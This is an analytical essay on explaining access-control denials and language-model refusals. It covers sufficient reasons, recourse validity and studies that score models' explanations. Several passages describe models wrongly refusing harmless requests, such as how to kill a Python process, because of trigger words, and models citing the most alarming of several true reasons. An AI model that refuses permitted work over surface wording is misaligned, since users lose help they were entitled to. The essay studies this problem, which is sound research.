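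This defeats an obvious test of explanations, in which a researcher changes one fact that the explanation cites, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the decision changes. The test works well for Request 2, where D, C and the missing approval each make the difference between denial and permission. For Request 1, the gate still denies the request after the researcher reinstates the account, so the suspension scores zero. The other three facts also score zero, as would the name of the file, which the gate never reads. Researchers also run tests of this kind on language models, and Arunkumar V points out that each factor taken alone has zero necessity when a decision is overdetermined. A low score then doesn't show whether the explanation was true.

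Changing all the cited facts together may still not reverse a decision. An explanation that cites the confidential file, the outside recipient and the missing approval gives a complete and correct reason for denying Request 1. But if the researcher changes all three, the suspension still blocks the request.

The guarantee test does separate the true reasons from the invented one. If we keep the suspension and vary everything else, the gate denies every request. If we keep the file's name and vary everything else, it allows some of them. Another way to separate the reasons is to remove the competing one first. Once the recipient is a colleague, the suspension alone determines whether the gate denies or allows the request, and the suspension's score rises from zero to one. Some accounts of actual causation also use this kind of adjustment. But it requires knowing the competing reasons, which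 is easy for a gate with a written rule and much harder for a model without one.

A denial with two sufficient reasons is not always overdetermined, because the reasons may share a necessary factor. The gate described earlier denies contractors' requests during office hours and requests for payroll files outside them. If a contractor requests a payroll file at noon, the sufficient reasons for the denial are {contractor, office hours} and {contractor, payroll file}. Both include the contractor's status, which is necessary, since the gate would have allowed the same request from an employee. The time of day is not necessary, so a contractor who is told about the office-hours rule and asks again in the evening will be denied under the payroll rule.

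By the same duality, a requester can reverse a denial by changing only facts within one true reason exactly when that reason shares a factor with every other sufficient reason. Arunkumar V uses this result to predict when a correct explanation will lack "recourse validity", meaning that no change to the facts it cites would reverse the denial without changing what was asked for. The contractor's two reasons both pass this test because each includes the contractor's status. Any pair in the two-out-of-three example also passes, even though no condition there is necessary. Neither reason for the denial of Request 1 passes, so an honest explanation that gives only one of them leaves the user with no way to get the file sent.

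### Why a permission takes longer to explain

The file-sending gate denies a request if either ground for denial applies, so it allows one only when neither does. The sufficient reason for allowing Request 3 is {not S, U}, because the account's good standing (not S) rules out the first ground and the user's approval (U) rules out the second. Both factors are necessary, so the gate would have denied the request if either had been different.

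For any decider with two outcomes, every sufficient reason for permission must contradict every sufficient reason for denial on at least one fact. Otherwise, some request could satisfy both reasons, and the decider would have to both allow and deny it. Marques-Silva reports a general form of this result, in which conditions that guarantee an outcome and conditions that guarantee its opposite always "break" each other.

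Suppose a larger gate checks for 50 separate warning signs, denies any request that shows at least one, and allows everything else. A complete explanation of a denial needs to name only one sign that is present. A permission has a single sufficient reason, the absence of all 50 signs, and each absence is necessary. Adding one sign to an allowed request would reverse the decision, but a denied request that shows six signs would have to lose all six to be allowed.

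Permissions can have several sufficient reasons too, when a request leaves more than one condition of a prohibition unmet. If an account in good standing sends an ordinary file to a colleague with approval, the type of file, the recipient or the approval is enough on its own to rule out the second ground for denial. The sufficient reasons are {not S, not D}, {not S, not C} and {not S, U}. Only the good standing is in all three, because nothing else can rule out the first ground.

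All of this depends on how the rules combine, not on whether the decision is a refusal. The policy system Cedar, for example, denies a request if a forbidding rule matches or if no permitting rule does. The explanation can be short in the first case, but in the second it has to rule out every permitting rule. Suppose only owners, invited editors and administrators may edit a document. A visitor is denied because they have none of these roles, and all three absences are necessary, since gaining any one of the roles would reverse the denial. Here the permission has the short explanation, at least as long as no prohibition could apply.

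When any prohibition can override a permission, though, "allowed because" is harder to use honestly than "denied because". Suppose the assistant says that the gate allowed Request 3 because the user had approved it. The approval was necessary but not sufficient, since the gate denies approved requests from suspended accounts. A user who believes this explanation will expect approval to be enough next time. "Allowed because you approved the send and your account is in good standing" passes both the guarantee test and the minimality test. With 50 prohibitions, a similar explanation would fill a page, mostly with problems that nobody suspected.

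Writing instead that no prohibition applied would not explain any particular permission, because this is true of every permission in a gate that allows whatever it does not forbid. A more useful short answer addresses the prohibition the user has in mind. Someone who asks why a confidential file could leave the company wants to know why the rule against sharing confidential files did not stop it, and "you had approved it" answers that. The answer is honest as long as the assistant presents the approval as what satisfied that rule, not as everything the permission depended on.

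The longer explanation is more useful to an auditor. If a faulty update stops the gate from reading whether accounts are suspended, the gate will still allow Request 3, but the sufficient reason will shrink from {not S, U} to {U}. The account's good standing would no longer appear in a log of complete reasons, and an attentive auditor could notice this before any suspended user had sent a file. If the log recorded only "allowed because the user approved", its entries would be the same before and after the fault.

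## Scoring explanations when the rule is known

A program that can list every sufficient reason for a denial can also score explanations of that denial by comparing them with the list. Arunkumar V did this in two papers in 2026. The first, *Content determination is the faithfulness bottleneck*, scored language models' explanations of one invented gate's decisions against the gate's exact sufficient reasons. Content determination is the part of text generation that involves choosing what to say, as opposed to how to word it. The second, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, uses rules from real access-control systems and benefit programs to show that a score from the first paper gives full marks to many explanations that don't help people get what they asked for.

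### Four scores

All the scores use the set of factors that an explanation cites as reasons. An explanation has fidelity if it cites a reason that appears in the gate's record of the decision, such as a prohibition that matched or a permission that was missing. Causal recall, the score from the first paper, is the largest share of any single sufficient reason's factors that the explanation cites. Causal precision is the share of the cited factors that belong to at least one sufficient reason, so it falls when an explanation cites irrelevant factors.

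An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the factors it cites would reverse the denial without changing what was asked for. The request must stay the same because many denials disappear if the person asks for something else. A student who wants one kind of federal aid gains little from hearing that another kind was available. Before scoring, a researcher therefore has to decide which factors make up the request and hold them fixed.

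This example uses three explanations of Request 1, in which a suspended account tries to send a confidential file outside the company without approval. The request's sufficient reasons are {S} and {D, C, not U}.

| Explanation of Request 1 | Causal recall | Causal precision | Recourse-valid if another file would do | Recourse-valid if it must be this file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The account is suspended" | 1 | 1 | no | no |
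| "The file is confidential" | 1/3 | 1 | no | no |
| "The account is suspended and the file is confidential" | 1 | 1 | yes | no |

The suspension is a complete sufficient reason, so any explanation that cites it has a causal recall of 1. The file's confidentiality is one of the three facts in the other sufficient reason. Precision is 1 for every explanation here because each cited fact belongs to some sufficient reason. If an explanation cited the suspension and the file's name, which the gate never reads, precision would drop to 1/2.

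Recourse validity depends on what the user wants. Suppose the user must send something to this outside recipient, but a version of the file without the confidential parts would do. Reinstating the account and replacing the file would together be enough, but neither alone would be, so the third explanation passes. If the user must send this particular file, its confidentiality is part of the request, and only an explanation that cites both the suspension and the missing approval passes.

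An explanation passes exactly when the changeable factors it cites include at least one from every sufficient reason, which follows from the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. It need not give any reason in full. For Request 2, "the file is confidential" cites one of the three factors in the only sufficient reason, but a user who replaces the file will have the request approved. An explanation can also pass by citing everything the requester could change, so Arunkumar V reports causal precision alongside recourse validity.

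### Seven rule systems

Two of the seven rule systems come from Cedar's example policies, one for a document-sharing service and one for a code-sharing site like GitHub. Two come from Gatekeeper, and the other three encode federal benefit rules on food assistance (SNAP), public housing and student aid. Each system has between five and ten factors and at most 5,376 possible cases, so Arunkumar V could compute the sufficient reasons for every denial. From each system he drew 30 denials with several sufficient reasons and 30 with only one, for a total of 420 denials.

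The rules alone show how often a single true reason will fail to give recourse. In six of the seven systems, among denials that have two or more reasons after the request itself is held fixed, 95% to 100% have no reason that gives recourse when cited alone. The exception is the GitHub-like system, where the reasons share a factor, the user's role, so any one of them points to a change that works.

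One of the Gatekeeper systems shows why the request has to be held fixed. It rejects certain privileged software when someone first installs it but not when someone updates it. If the request could change, every explanation that mentions the installation would pass, because the person could "make this an update", which doesn't help someone who needs to install the software.

Twenty language models, from open models with 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the explanations. Each answered every prompt five times. The 11 smallest models explained all 420 denials, and the other nine explained the 210 that had several reasons. With variations in the prompt, this produced 141,750 explanations.

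Another language model, Qwen3-14B, read each explanation and listed the factors it presented as reasons. Every score depends on this step, so Arunkumar V checked it by having a second model, Gemma-3-12B, repeat the extraction on about 3,400 explanations. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.90 for six of the models and 0.83 for the other 14. Arunkumar V also labeled 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict on recourse as Qwen3-14B for 95% of them. In eight of the nine disagreements, Qwen3-14B's verdict was more generous. One person's labels are limited evidence for so many scores, and Qwen3-14B also graded its own explanations, but errors of this size could not produce the differences reported below.

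### True reasons that leave people denied

If true explanations were generally useful, fidelity would predict recourse validity. Arunkumar V measured how well it does with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse has a higher fidelity score than a randomly chosen one that does not, with ties counted as half. A perfect predictor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

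Fidelity predicted recourse in the smaller models' explanations with an AUROC of 0.93 for denials with one sufficient reason, but only 0.49 for denials with several. Causal recall and causal precision did no better, at 0.48 each across all 20 models. The GitHub-like system again differed, with an AUROC of 0.78 for fidelity, as expected if a single reason is useful because of shared factors.

Of the 17,859 explanations with a causal recall of 1, 37% would leave the requester denied however they changed the facts cited. For Gemma-3-12B, the share was 79%. The number of facts in an explanation predicted recourse better (AUROC 0.75) than whether they were the right ones, since an explanation that names more facts has more chances to include one from every reason for the denial.

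The smaller models even did worse than a random selection of relevant facts. For each model, Arunkumar V took the facts that belonged to at least one sufficient reason and randomly drew as many as the model had cited. These random sets gave recourse more often than any of the 11 models did. This is probably because a well-constructed explanation develops one ground fully, while random facts are scattered over several. Focusing on one ground makes an explanation coherent but less useful to someone who has to deal with all of them.

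Larger models did much better. The five frontier models gave recourse in 92–99% of denials with several reasons, compared with 44–97% for open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and 23–70% for those with 8 to 21 billion. Reasoning before answering also helped a lot. When Arunkumar V turned on or increased reasoning for four of the open models, their rates rose from 40–77% to 89–99%, although they cited less than one extra fact on average.

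All groups did worse as the number of reasons increased. The table shows the average share of explanations that were recourse-valid, by the number of reasons that remain when the request itself is held fixed.

| Reasons for the denial | Facts that must change, on average | Frontier models | Four open models, reasoning | Smaller open models | The same, asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
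| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 96% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 99% | 97% | 59% | 90% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 98% | 92% | 33% | 71% |
| 4 or more | 4.5 | 84% | 76% | 12% | 43% |

The last row is based on only 34 denials. Frontier models also ran at low reasoning effort, except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at its default. At high effort on the same 34 denials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Haiku only from 76% to 78%. Low reasoning effort therefore explains part of the fall, at least in the strongest models.

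### Which of the true reasons a model gives

Arunkumar V studied how a model chooses which one reason to give when several are true. He used GlassGate, the invented gate from his first paper. GlassGate controls an AI agent's actions by reading ten factors and checking eight blocking rules in order, and the first rule that matches decides. He took 100 blocked requests that each had at least two sufficient reasons.

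Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the reason belonging to the deciding rule in 95% of its explanations. Five open models did so in only 36% to 59% of theirs, although 75% to 99% of their explanations contained some complete, true reason. Reversing the order of the rules never changed a decision, but it raised the recourse validity of Llama-3.1-8B's explanations from 0.32 to 0.65.

He then told the models that every matching rule applied independently and that the order of the rules didn't matter. When the open models gave a single reason, it was most often that the agent was writing to an unknown internet domain. For two of them, the second most common reason was that an intern was exporting financial data in bulk. He moved the rules for these two reasons to the middle of the list and tested three models, and both reasons were still among those given most often. The models also showed no preference for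 short reasons, picking a smallest sufficient reason less often than random choice would have.

These explanations were true and faithful to the gate's decision, but the models apparently chose among the true reasons by how alarming they sounded. A manager who read a log of such explanations would overestimate how many requests involved interns and bulk exports. This distortion cannot be detected by scoring explanations individually, because it appears only across many of them.

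### Judges, prompts and advice

Exact scoring needs an executable rule. Many organizations don't have one, and often use another language model to judge the explanations instead. Arunkumar V had three such judges rate 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5, given the case and the policy.

When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings predicted recourse with AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.62 and barely tracked fidelity. The same judges were also asked whether the request would be allowed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons. Those ratings predicted recourse with an AUROC of 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. Strong judges can therefore give useful ratings when asked this question, but the exact scores were needed to identify which judges were strong. Ratings of general quality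 also predicted recourse well, partly because the judges gave them right after answering the question about outcomes. When Luna was asked only about quality, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

The most effective change to the explainers' prompts was adding one sentence that asked for every rule or missing permission that caused the denial, "not only one". Recourse validity rose for all 14 open models that had started below 0.90. Gemma-3-12B rose from 0.23 to 0.84, so it had already been able to find the other reasons. The explanations also became longer and less precise. The smaller models cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and precision fell for 10 of the 11.

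Asking three of the models to tell the person exactly what would need to change had almost no effect. The models apparently took one ground for the denial and described how to remove it. Computing the sufficient reasons first and putting them in the prompt worked best for these three models, raising recourse validity to 0.95 on average. An organization that runs a gate with a written rule can do this, so that the language model is responsible only for the wording.

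Recourse validity is a generous measure, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, even one it never suggests. To test the advice, Arunkumar V extracted the specific changes that the three models proposed when asked what would need to change, applied them to the request and ran the gate again. The gate allowed the request in only 17% to 21% of cases. The advice worked 59% to 64% of the time when the explanation was recourse-valid, and at most 2% of the time when it was not. In a related test, 13 models addressed the applicant directly with no length limit, and their advice worked in 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model. Nobody checked this second extraction by hand, so these figures are less reliable than the ones for recourse validity.

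Six language models standing in for readers had similar difficulties when they read plain-language denials and chose which facts to change. When the explanation gave one correct reason, their changes addressed every ground for denial in 1% to 4% of trials. When it gave all the reasons, they did so in 11% to 96%. It is unknown whether people would do better, but a reader who sees one reason has no sign that a second exists.

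### One reason, every reason, or enough to act on

For some purposes, an explanation can give just one sufficient reason. A supervisor who wants to know whether there were grounds for a gate's denial needs to know only about the suspension, which is sufficient by itself. A standard that accepts one reason is also easy to apply, since any true and minimal explanation passes.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on tasks that ranged from reading contracts to checking whether basketball trades were allowed. Each model was given written rules and the facts of a case, and had to decide the case itself and write out its reasoning. The reasoning counts as complete only if it judges every required condition correctly, with the right rules and evidence, and combines the judgments properly. Zhao and colleagues note that this is stricter than asking for a minimal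 sufficient proof. An argument that stops at the first decisive fact may be valid and still count as incomplete.

On average, 40.2% of the models' correct answers came with incomplete reasoning by this standard. Some of that reasoning would also fail the weaker standard. In one of the benchmark's examples, two answers correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The other recognizes the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it. A missed deadline doesn't guarantee rejection when the claimant has a waiver, so the first answer gives no sufficient reason. The 40.2% thus includes sound but brief arguments, which aren't clearly at fault, as well as bad ones.

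The stricter standard is also harder to enforce. Among correct answers, the best of eighteen automatic evaluators separated complete from incomplete reasoning with an AUROC of 0.57, even though the language-model judges among them had a detailed list of what to check. When Zhao and colleagues told the six models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence, the share of incomplete reasoning fell by about two percentage points in free prose and just over one in structured form. Arunkumar V's models improved far more after a similar request, but they already had the decision and only had to list what caused it.

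Requiring a separate statement of every sufficient reason would be absurd in a case like the request with 20 warning signs. A sensible version of the standard would require every ground but let the writer combine them, though even then the list can be too long to help anyone.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on Regulation B, the US rule on credit denials, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". But a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the denial. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that lenders give no more than four reasons in practice.

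Four reasons may be enough when a lender adds up points, because an applicant who improves on two of the named factors can pass the threshold even if the others stay weak. But when the rule is a set of independent prohibitions, an applicant who clears four of them is still ineligible if a fifth applies. In Arunkumar V's denials with four or more reasons, 4.5 facts had to change on average, so in at least some of them a notice with four facts could not have been enough. The commentary separately requires a lender that denies an application because of an automatic-denial factor, such as a bankruptcy, to disclose that factor. It doesn't discuss what to do when several such factors apply at once.

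The same commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short. Barocas and colleagues take this as a sign that credit notices serve a different purpose from counterfactual explanations. The principal reasons in a notice justify the decision by showing applicants what counted against them, while a counterfactual shows them what to do next by describing a change that would have led to approval. The two can conflict, because the factors that weighed most may be ones an applicant can't change. An explanation that focuses on the easiest changes might then hide, for example, that the decision depended largely on race, and mislead the applicant into thinking the outcome was under their control.

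This is a good reason not to judge explanations by recourse alone. Arunkumar V also found that, when citizenship, age and other facts that applicants can't reasonably change are held fixed, between 45% and 86% of the possible denials with several reasons in the three benefit systems have no remedy. Applicants in this position need to be told that nothing they can do will help, but he did not test whether the models' explanations would include this.

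Advice can also fail because it leaves out relevant facts. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who is told to increase her income. She changes jobs to do so and is rejected again because her time with the new employer is too short. The lender never told her that length of employment mattered. She received a contrastive explanation of what to change, but she also needed the sufficient reason for approval, which includes the facts that must stay the same.

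A reasonable standard would depend on the reader. An audit log should contain every reason for a decision, because an auditor may be looking for any of them. A denied person needs enough facts to act on, and a warning if no action will work. Arunkumar V recommends that explanations of benefit decisions either name every reason or say that more than one applies. Saying that more than one applies adds only a clause and avoids the false impression that the stated reason was the only obstacle. It does not tell the person what else to fix, so it is a minimum for when the full list is unavailable or must stay secret.

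### When the rule is secret

Full explanations of access denials can help an intruder. Suppose someone steals a password and tries to send a confidential file through the office assistant. If the assistant cites both the suspended account and the missing approval, the thief learns which two safeguards to defeat. Citing only the suspension reveals less, though the thief may learn about the missing approval on the next attempt.

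Security researchers noticed this conflict long before language models wrote explanations. *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) proposed a system that works out how a denied user could gain access, then checks a second policy that governs what users may learn about the access policy. Cloud providers now draw similar distinctions. For example, AWS error messages name the exact policy behind a denial only for requests within the same account or organization (AWS, 2026).

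Barocas and colleagues point out that if a commercial lender offers many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, outsiders may learn enough to reconstruct its model and game it. Lenders are therefore unlikely to adopt the most informative kinds of explanation voluntarily.

Arunkumar V accepts the objection for access control but replies that "the balance runs the other way" for benefits. An applicant who hears only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and be denied again, losing time and benefits. There is also much less to protect, because the eligibility rules in his benchmark are published federal regulations. A complete explanation shows applicants how the rule applies to their case but reveals nothing about the rule that they could not look up. The objection would be stronger for an agency that screened applications for fraud using undisclosed criteria.

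### Explaining a gate, not oneself

A gate made every decision in Arunkumar V's experiments, so a model could earn perfect scores by carefully reading the policy and the facts in its prompt. Gemma-4-31B's good explanations depended on having the policy text. Without it, the model's recourse validity fell from 0.97 to 0.58, and from 1.00 to 0.15 for public housing.

In RGDT-Bench, the models make the decisions themselves, but Zhao and colleagues compare the written reasoning with the rules of the case, not with whatever led the model to its answer. A model might guess the answer and then write a complete justification for it. Other studies, such as *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), do test the reasons models give for their own decisions.

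When a model itself refuses a request, there is no gate to compute the reasons from. To score the model's explanation the way Arunkumar V scores explanations of a gate, a researcher would have to decide what counts as a factor in an ordinary written request, what other values each factor could have taken, and how to find out what the model would do for every combination of values.

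## Carrying the definition over to a language model

Unlike a gate, a language model that makes its own refusal decisions reads free text. This text is not divided into factors, and there is no list of what the rest of it could have been. The model may also refuse a request once and answer the same request later. An evaluator therefore has to choose the factors, the alternatives and a way to handle the randomness, and each choice affects which explanations pass the test.

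### What counts as a factor

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) gives an example of a model wrongly refusing a harmless request. A user asked a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, "How can I kill a Python process?", meaning how to stop a running Python program. The model replied that it could not assist with "illegal or harmful activities".

*XSTest* (2023), a test suite for refusals of this kind, attributes them mainly to lexical overfitting, an excessive reaction to particular words. For simplicity, suppose a model refuses every request containing the word "kill" and answers all others. The sufficient reason for refusing the Python question then depends on how we divide the text.

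| Factors | Sufficient reason for the refusal |
|---|---|
| Single words | "kill" |
| Two passages: "How can I" and "kill a Python process" | "kill a Python process" |
| Three concepts: asks for instructions, concerns computing, aims to end a running program | none |
| The same concepts plus "uses violent wording" | none |

The reason in the second row is correct but misleading, because a user who reads it may conclude that the model won't discuss Python processes. The third row has no sufficient reason, because "How can I stop a Python process?" shares all three concepts and gets an answer. Adding "uses violent wording" still doesn't produce a sufficient reason, since this model would also answer "How can I murder a Python process?"

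Darwiche and Hirth prove that every decision has a sufficient reason, assuming that the factors determine the decision. A gate's factors do determine its decision, but an evaluator's list of concepts may not determine the model's. If even the full list doesn't guarantee the refusal, the evaluator should look for a missing factor before concluding that the refusal had no reason.

Researchers have tried several levels of detail. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models, which scores how much each part of a text influenced the output. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention. Concepts such as "asks for medical advice" are closer to how people give reasons, but a list of concepts alone would miss the cause of the Python refusal.

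There is good evidence that single words can cause refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers to harmful requests that opened with a stock refusal and then explained it. The resulting model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, saying that it could not help with anything that "could potentially cause harm or damage". In another experiment, they attached the stock refusal only to training examples that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" requests that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while requests containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" changed by two percentage points at most. (Answers to requests about money also fell, but they did so whichever word Kim and Kim chose.)

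They also measured which words in a harmless request most affected how the model began its reply. These words were risky-sounding in 48 of 79 requests from XSTest, had little meaning in 24, and carried the content of the request in only seven. A hand count for one small model is limited evidence, but it suggests that an explanation such as "I refused because of the words 'how do I'" might be faithful even though nobody would accept it as a reason.

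Some influences are hard to express as the presence of a word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that the usual wording of the Python question contains the phrase "how to kill a python", which on its own would be about a snake. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removes the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples and treats the remaining wording as possible triggers. In a model's internal representations, harmless requests that it refused were closer to these triggers than those it accepted. The factor in such cases may be overall resemblance, and an evaluator could add that to the list only by specifying how to measure it.

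The request is also only part of the model's input. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) finds that wrongful refusals vary with the persona a model is told to adopt and with the phrasing of the task, and that models tend to refuse more when the prompt doesn't require an answer. An evaluator can include such context among the factors or hold it fixed, but results obtained with a fixed context apply only to that context.

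The reason the model gave for refusing the Python question, "illegal or harmful activities", has no obvious place in any of these lists. The request doesn't mention such activities, and the user doesn't want to do anything illegal or harmful. The reason may well be true as a report of how the model classified the request, but then it is a fact about the model and comes close to restating the refusal. It doesn't identify what in the request led to that classification, so the user can't tell from it that replacing "kill" with "stop" would have been enough.

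Evaluators can avoid loose reasons like this by making models choose from a list. *Necessary or Sufficient?* had models match clients with financial advisors and name the three facts about the client that mattered most. When the models could use their own words, 93% of the named factors changed when they received the same question again, compared with 24% when they used a fixed list of names. Part of this improvement comes from paraphrases no longer counting as changes. But if the true reason, such as "contains the word 'kill'", is not on the list, a model that would have given it has to give another one.

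### What the other factors could have been

Each factor in the file-sending example has only two possible values, but the rest of a message to a language model could have been almost anything. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three kinds of sufficient reason according to what replaces the factors outside the set X:

- X is a baseline sufficient reason if the decision stays the same when every other factor takes one fixed neutral value, such as a blank.
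- X is a robust sufficient reason if the decision stays the same for every permitted combination of values of the other factors. A gate's sufficient reasons are of this kind, with all possible combinations permitted.
- X is a probabilistic sufficient reason if the decision stays the same with at least a stated probability when the other factors vary according to a stated distribution.

In each case, we can add the requirement that X contain nothing superfluous.

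The baseline version needs only one test. To find out whether "kill" is a baseline sufficient reason, we blank out the rest of the Python question and send the model only that word. But a model that refuses nearly every sentence containing "kill" might respond to the word alone by asking what the user means. The word would then fail the test even though it caused the refusals. Words could also pass the test without having caused the original refusal, because a model might refuse a garbled message that looks like an attempt to get around the safeguards.

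Bassan and colleagues warn that mixing real and substituted values can produce inputs unlike those the model was built for, and its response to these is poor evidence of what drove its response to a normal input. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, describes this as a major concern about tests that alter a model's input. The mask is at least familiar to models trained to fill in masked words, but most chat models learn by predicting the next word and have no such mask. Bassan and colleagues propose training a network to output a sufficient reason along with each prediction, so that it encounters partly masked inputs during training. This changes the network, so the method can't explain why an existing model refused a past request.

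Another remedy is to replace text with other natural text, but the result depends heavily on the replacement. In one task in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, models rated the risk of prompts and named the risky elements behind each rating. Replacing the element they named first with a different kind of risk changed the rating 71% of the time, while replacing it with another example of the same kind changed the rating only 31% of the time. The first replacement tests whether it matters that the prompt contains, say, a request for illegal advice, and the second tests whether the exact wording of that request matters.

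Robust sufficient reasons are almost unattainable for free text. If only "kill" stays fixed, the rest of the message could make it a request to translate "kill" into French, or a long argument that gets the model to break its rules. If the model answers even one such message, "kill" does not guarantee a refusal. Fixing more of the original text may not help, because removing a comma can be enough to change a model's output, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. An evaluator can limit the alternatives to ordinary questions about how to kill something, but the guarantee then covers only those questions.

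Probabilistic sufficient reasons allow some exceptions, so they can be shorter. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a decision tree where two facts together guarantee the outcome. With only one of those facts fixed, the outcome stays the same in 15 of the 16 possible cases, so at a threshold of 0.93 the explanation needs only that fact. The paper treats every combination of values as equally likely. That is a reasonable default for a small tree, but most combinations of words are gibberish, so an evaluator of a language model has to decide which messages to count and how much weight to give each.

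Whether a word counts as a sufficient reason can depend on where we draw the alternatives from. Suppose a model refuses 95% of messages containing "kill" on a general chat service but only 40% of those on a programming forum. With a threshold of 0.9, the word is a sufficient reason for the refusal if we draw the alternatives from the chat service, but not from the forum.

*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) proves that the same can happen to any explanation that doesn't determine the model's output. If two inputs fit the explanation but lead to different outputs, the explanation is sufficient when only one of them ever occurs and insufficient when both do. So a claim that an explanation is sufficient needs to specify the distribution of inputs, unless every input that fits the explanation leads to the same output.

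Finding suitable inputs is harder for free-text explanations than for a list of factors. A catalogue of explanation tests from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) includes one that collects inputs with matching explanations and checks whether the outputs also match. This test doesn't work for refusals, because a model normally writes "I can't help with harmful activities" only when it refuses, so the outputs match even if the explanation is uninformative. The test should instead use requests to which the stated reason applies, whether or not the model refuses them. *Self-CTRL* (2026) takes this approach. If a model states that it won't respond to requests that invoke cultural discrimination, the statement is meaningful only if it predicts the model's behavior on such requests. The model must answer them without seeing its earlier statement, because otherwise it could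 act to match that statement.

Nguyen and colleagues have the model itself supply the inputs. Their score, SCSuff, stands for self-consistent sufficiency and works as follows:

1. The model receives the original input and produces an output.
2. It writes an explanation.
3. Given that explanation, it writes alternative inputs that could have the same explanation.
4. It responds to each alternative under the original task instructions.
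5. The evaluator compares the distribution of these outputs with that of the original output.

The alternatives reflect the model's own beliefs about which inputs fit the explanation. This avoids a limitation of earlier tests, which plant a hint in the input and check whether the explanation mentions it, and so detect only the influences that a researcher thought to plant. It also favors the model, which in effect supplies its own test inputs. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient "even in this favorable setting". Scores were only weakly correlated with a model's size, its accuracy or the uncertainty of its outputs. Where targeted tests were possible, their results matched those of SCSuff. The model's internal state at the final token also predicted which explanations would score highest and lowest, which might help developers detect bad explanations without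 running the whole procedure.

An evaluator who uses SCSuff on refusals needs a separate check that the stated reason is true of the original request, because a false reason could still score well. Given only the explanation that it can't assist with illegal or harmful activities, a model would probably write requests about picking locks or making weapons, and then refuse them. These outputs would match the original refusal, so the explanation would get a high score even though the Python question involved nothing illegal or harmful. A sufficient reason for a gate's decision can't be false in this way, because it consists of facts about the request.

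Some work on self-explanations uses "sufficiency" in a different sense. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, gave one model's explanations of science questions to a second model and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer. An explanation can score well on this measure because it contains helpful science, even if it had no part in how the first model chose its answer. In English, the second model already assigned the correct answer an average probability of 81% without an explanation.

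### When the same request gets different answers

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Another model labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely word, the label still changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes these changes to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to errors in the labeling.

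One request for harmful instructions received three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. There is no single decision to explain, so the yes/no function f that describes a gate doesn't fit. We can replace f with a refusal rate r(y), the probability that the model refuses request y under fixed settings. A set of factors is then sufficient at threshold t if the average refusal rate over the alternatives that share those factors with the actual request is at least t.

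Measuring a refusal rate requires a rule for what counts as a refusal, since a partial answer could be labeled as one or not. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of Larsen's judges gave changing labels to 32% of prompts and the other to 27%. Measuring the rate also takes many samples. Larsen recommends up to ten replies per prompt to establish a model's usual decision, but ten replies can't reliably distinguish a refusal rate of 0.9 from one of 0.8. If the true rate is 0.9, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.09 with ten replies and 0.03 with a hundred.

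Averaging also breaks the logic of the deletion procedure, which assumes that adding a factor never destroys a guarantee. With averages, adding a factor can lower the refusal rate.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 requests, of which 100 contain "kill". The model answers all 900 of the others, including ten that contain both "Python" and "process". It refuses the "kill" requests at these rates:

| Requests containing "kill" | Number | Average refusal rate |
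|---|---|---|
| with neither "Python" nor "process" | 70 | 1.0 |
| with "Python" only | 10 | 0.6 |
| with "process" only | 10 | 0.6 |
| with both | 10 | 0.9 |

The pattern is invented but not absurd. "Kill" alone nearly always leads to a refusal, a hint of computing makes the model more lenient, and the exact combination in our example happens to set it off again. With a threshold of 0.9, these are the sets that matter for the Python question:

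| Words held fixed | Calculation | Average refusal rate | Sufficient at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill, Python, process | 9/10 | 0.90 | yes |
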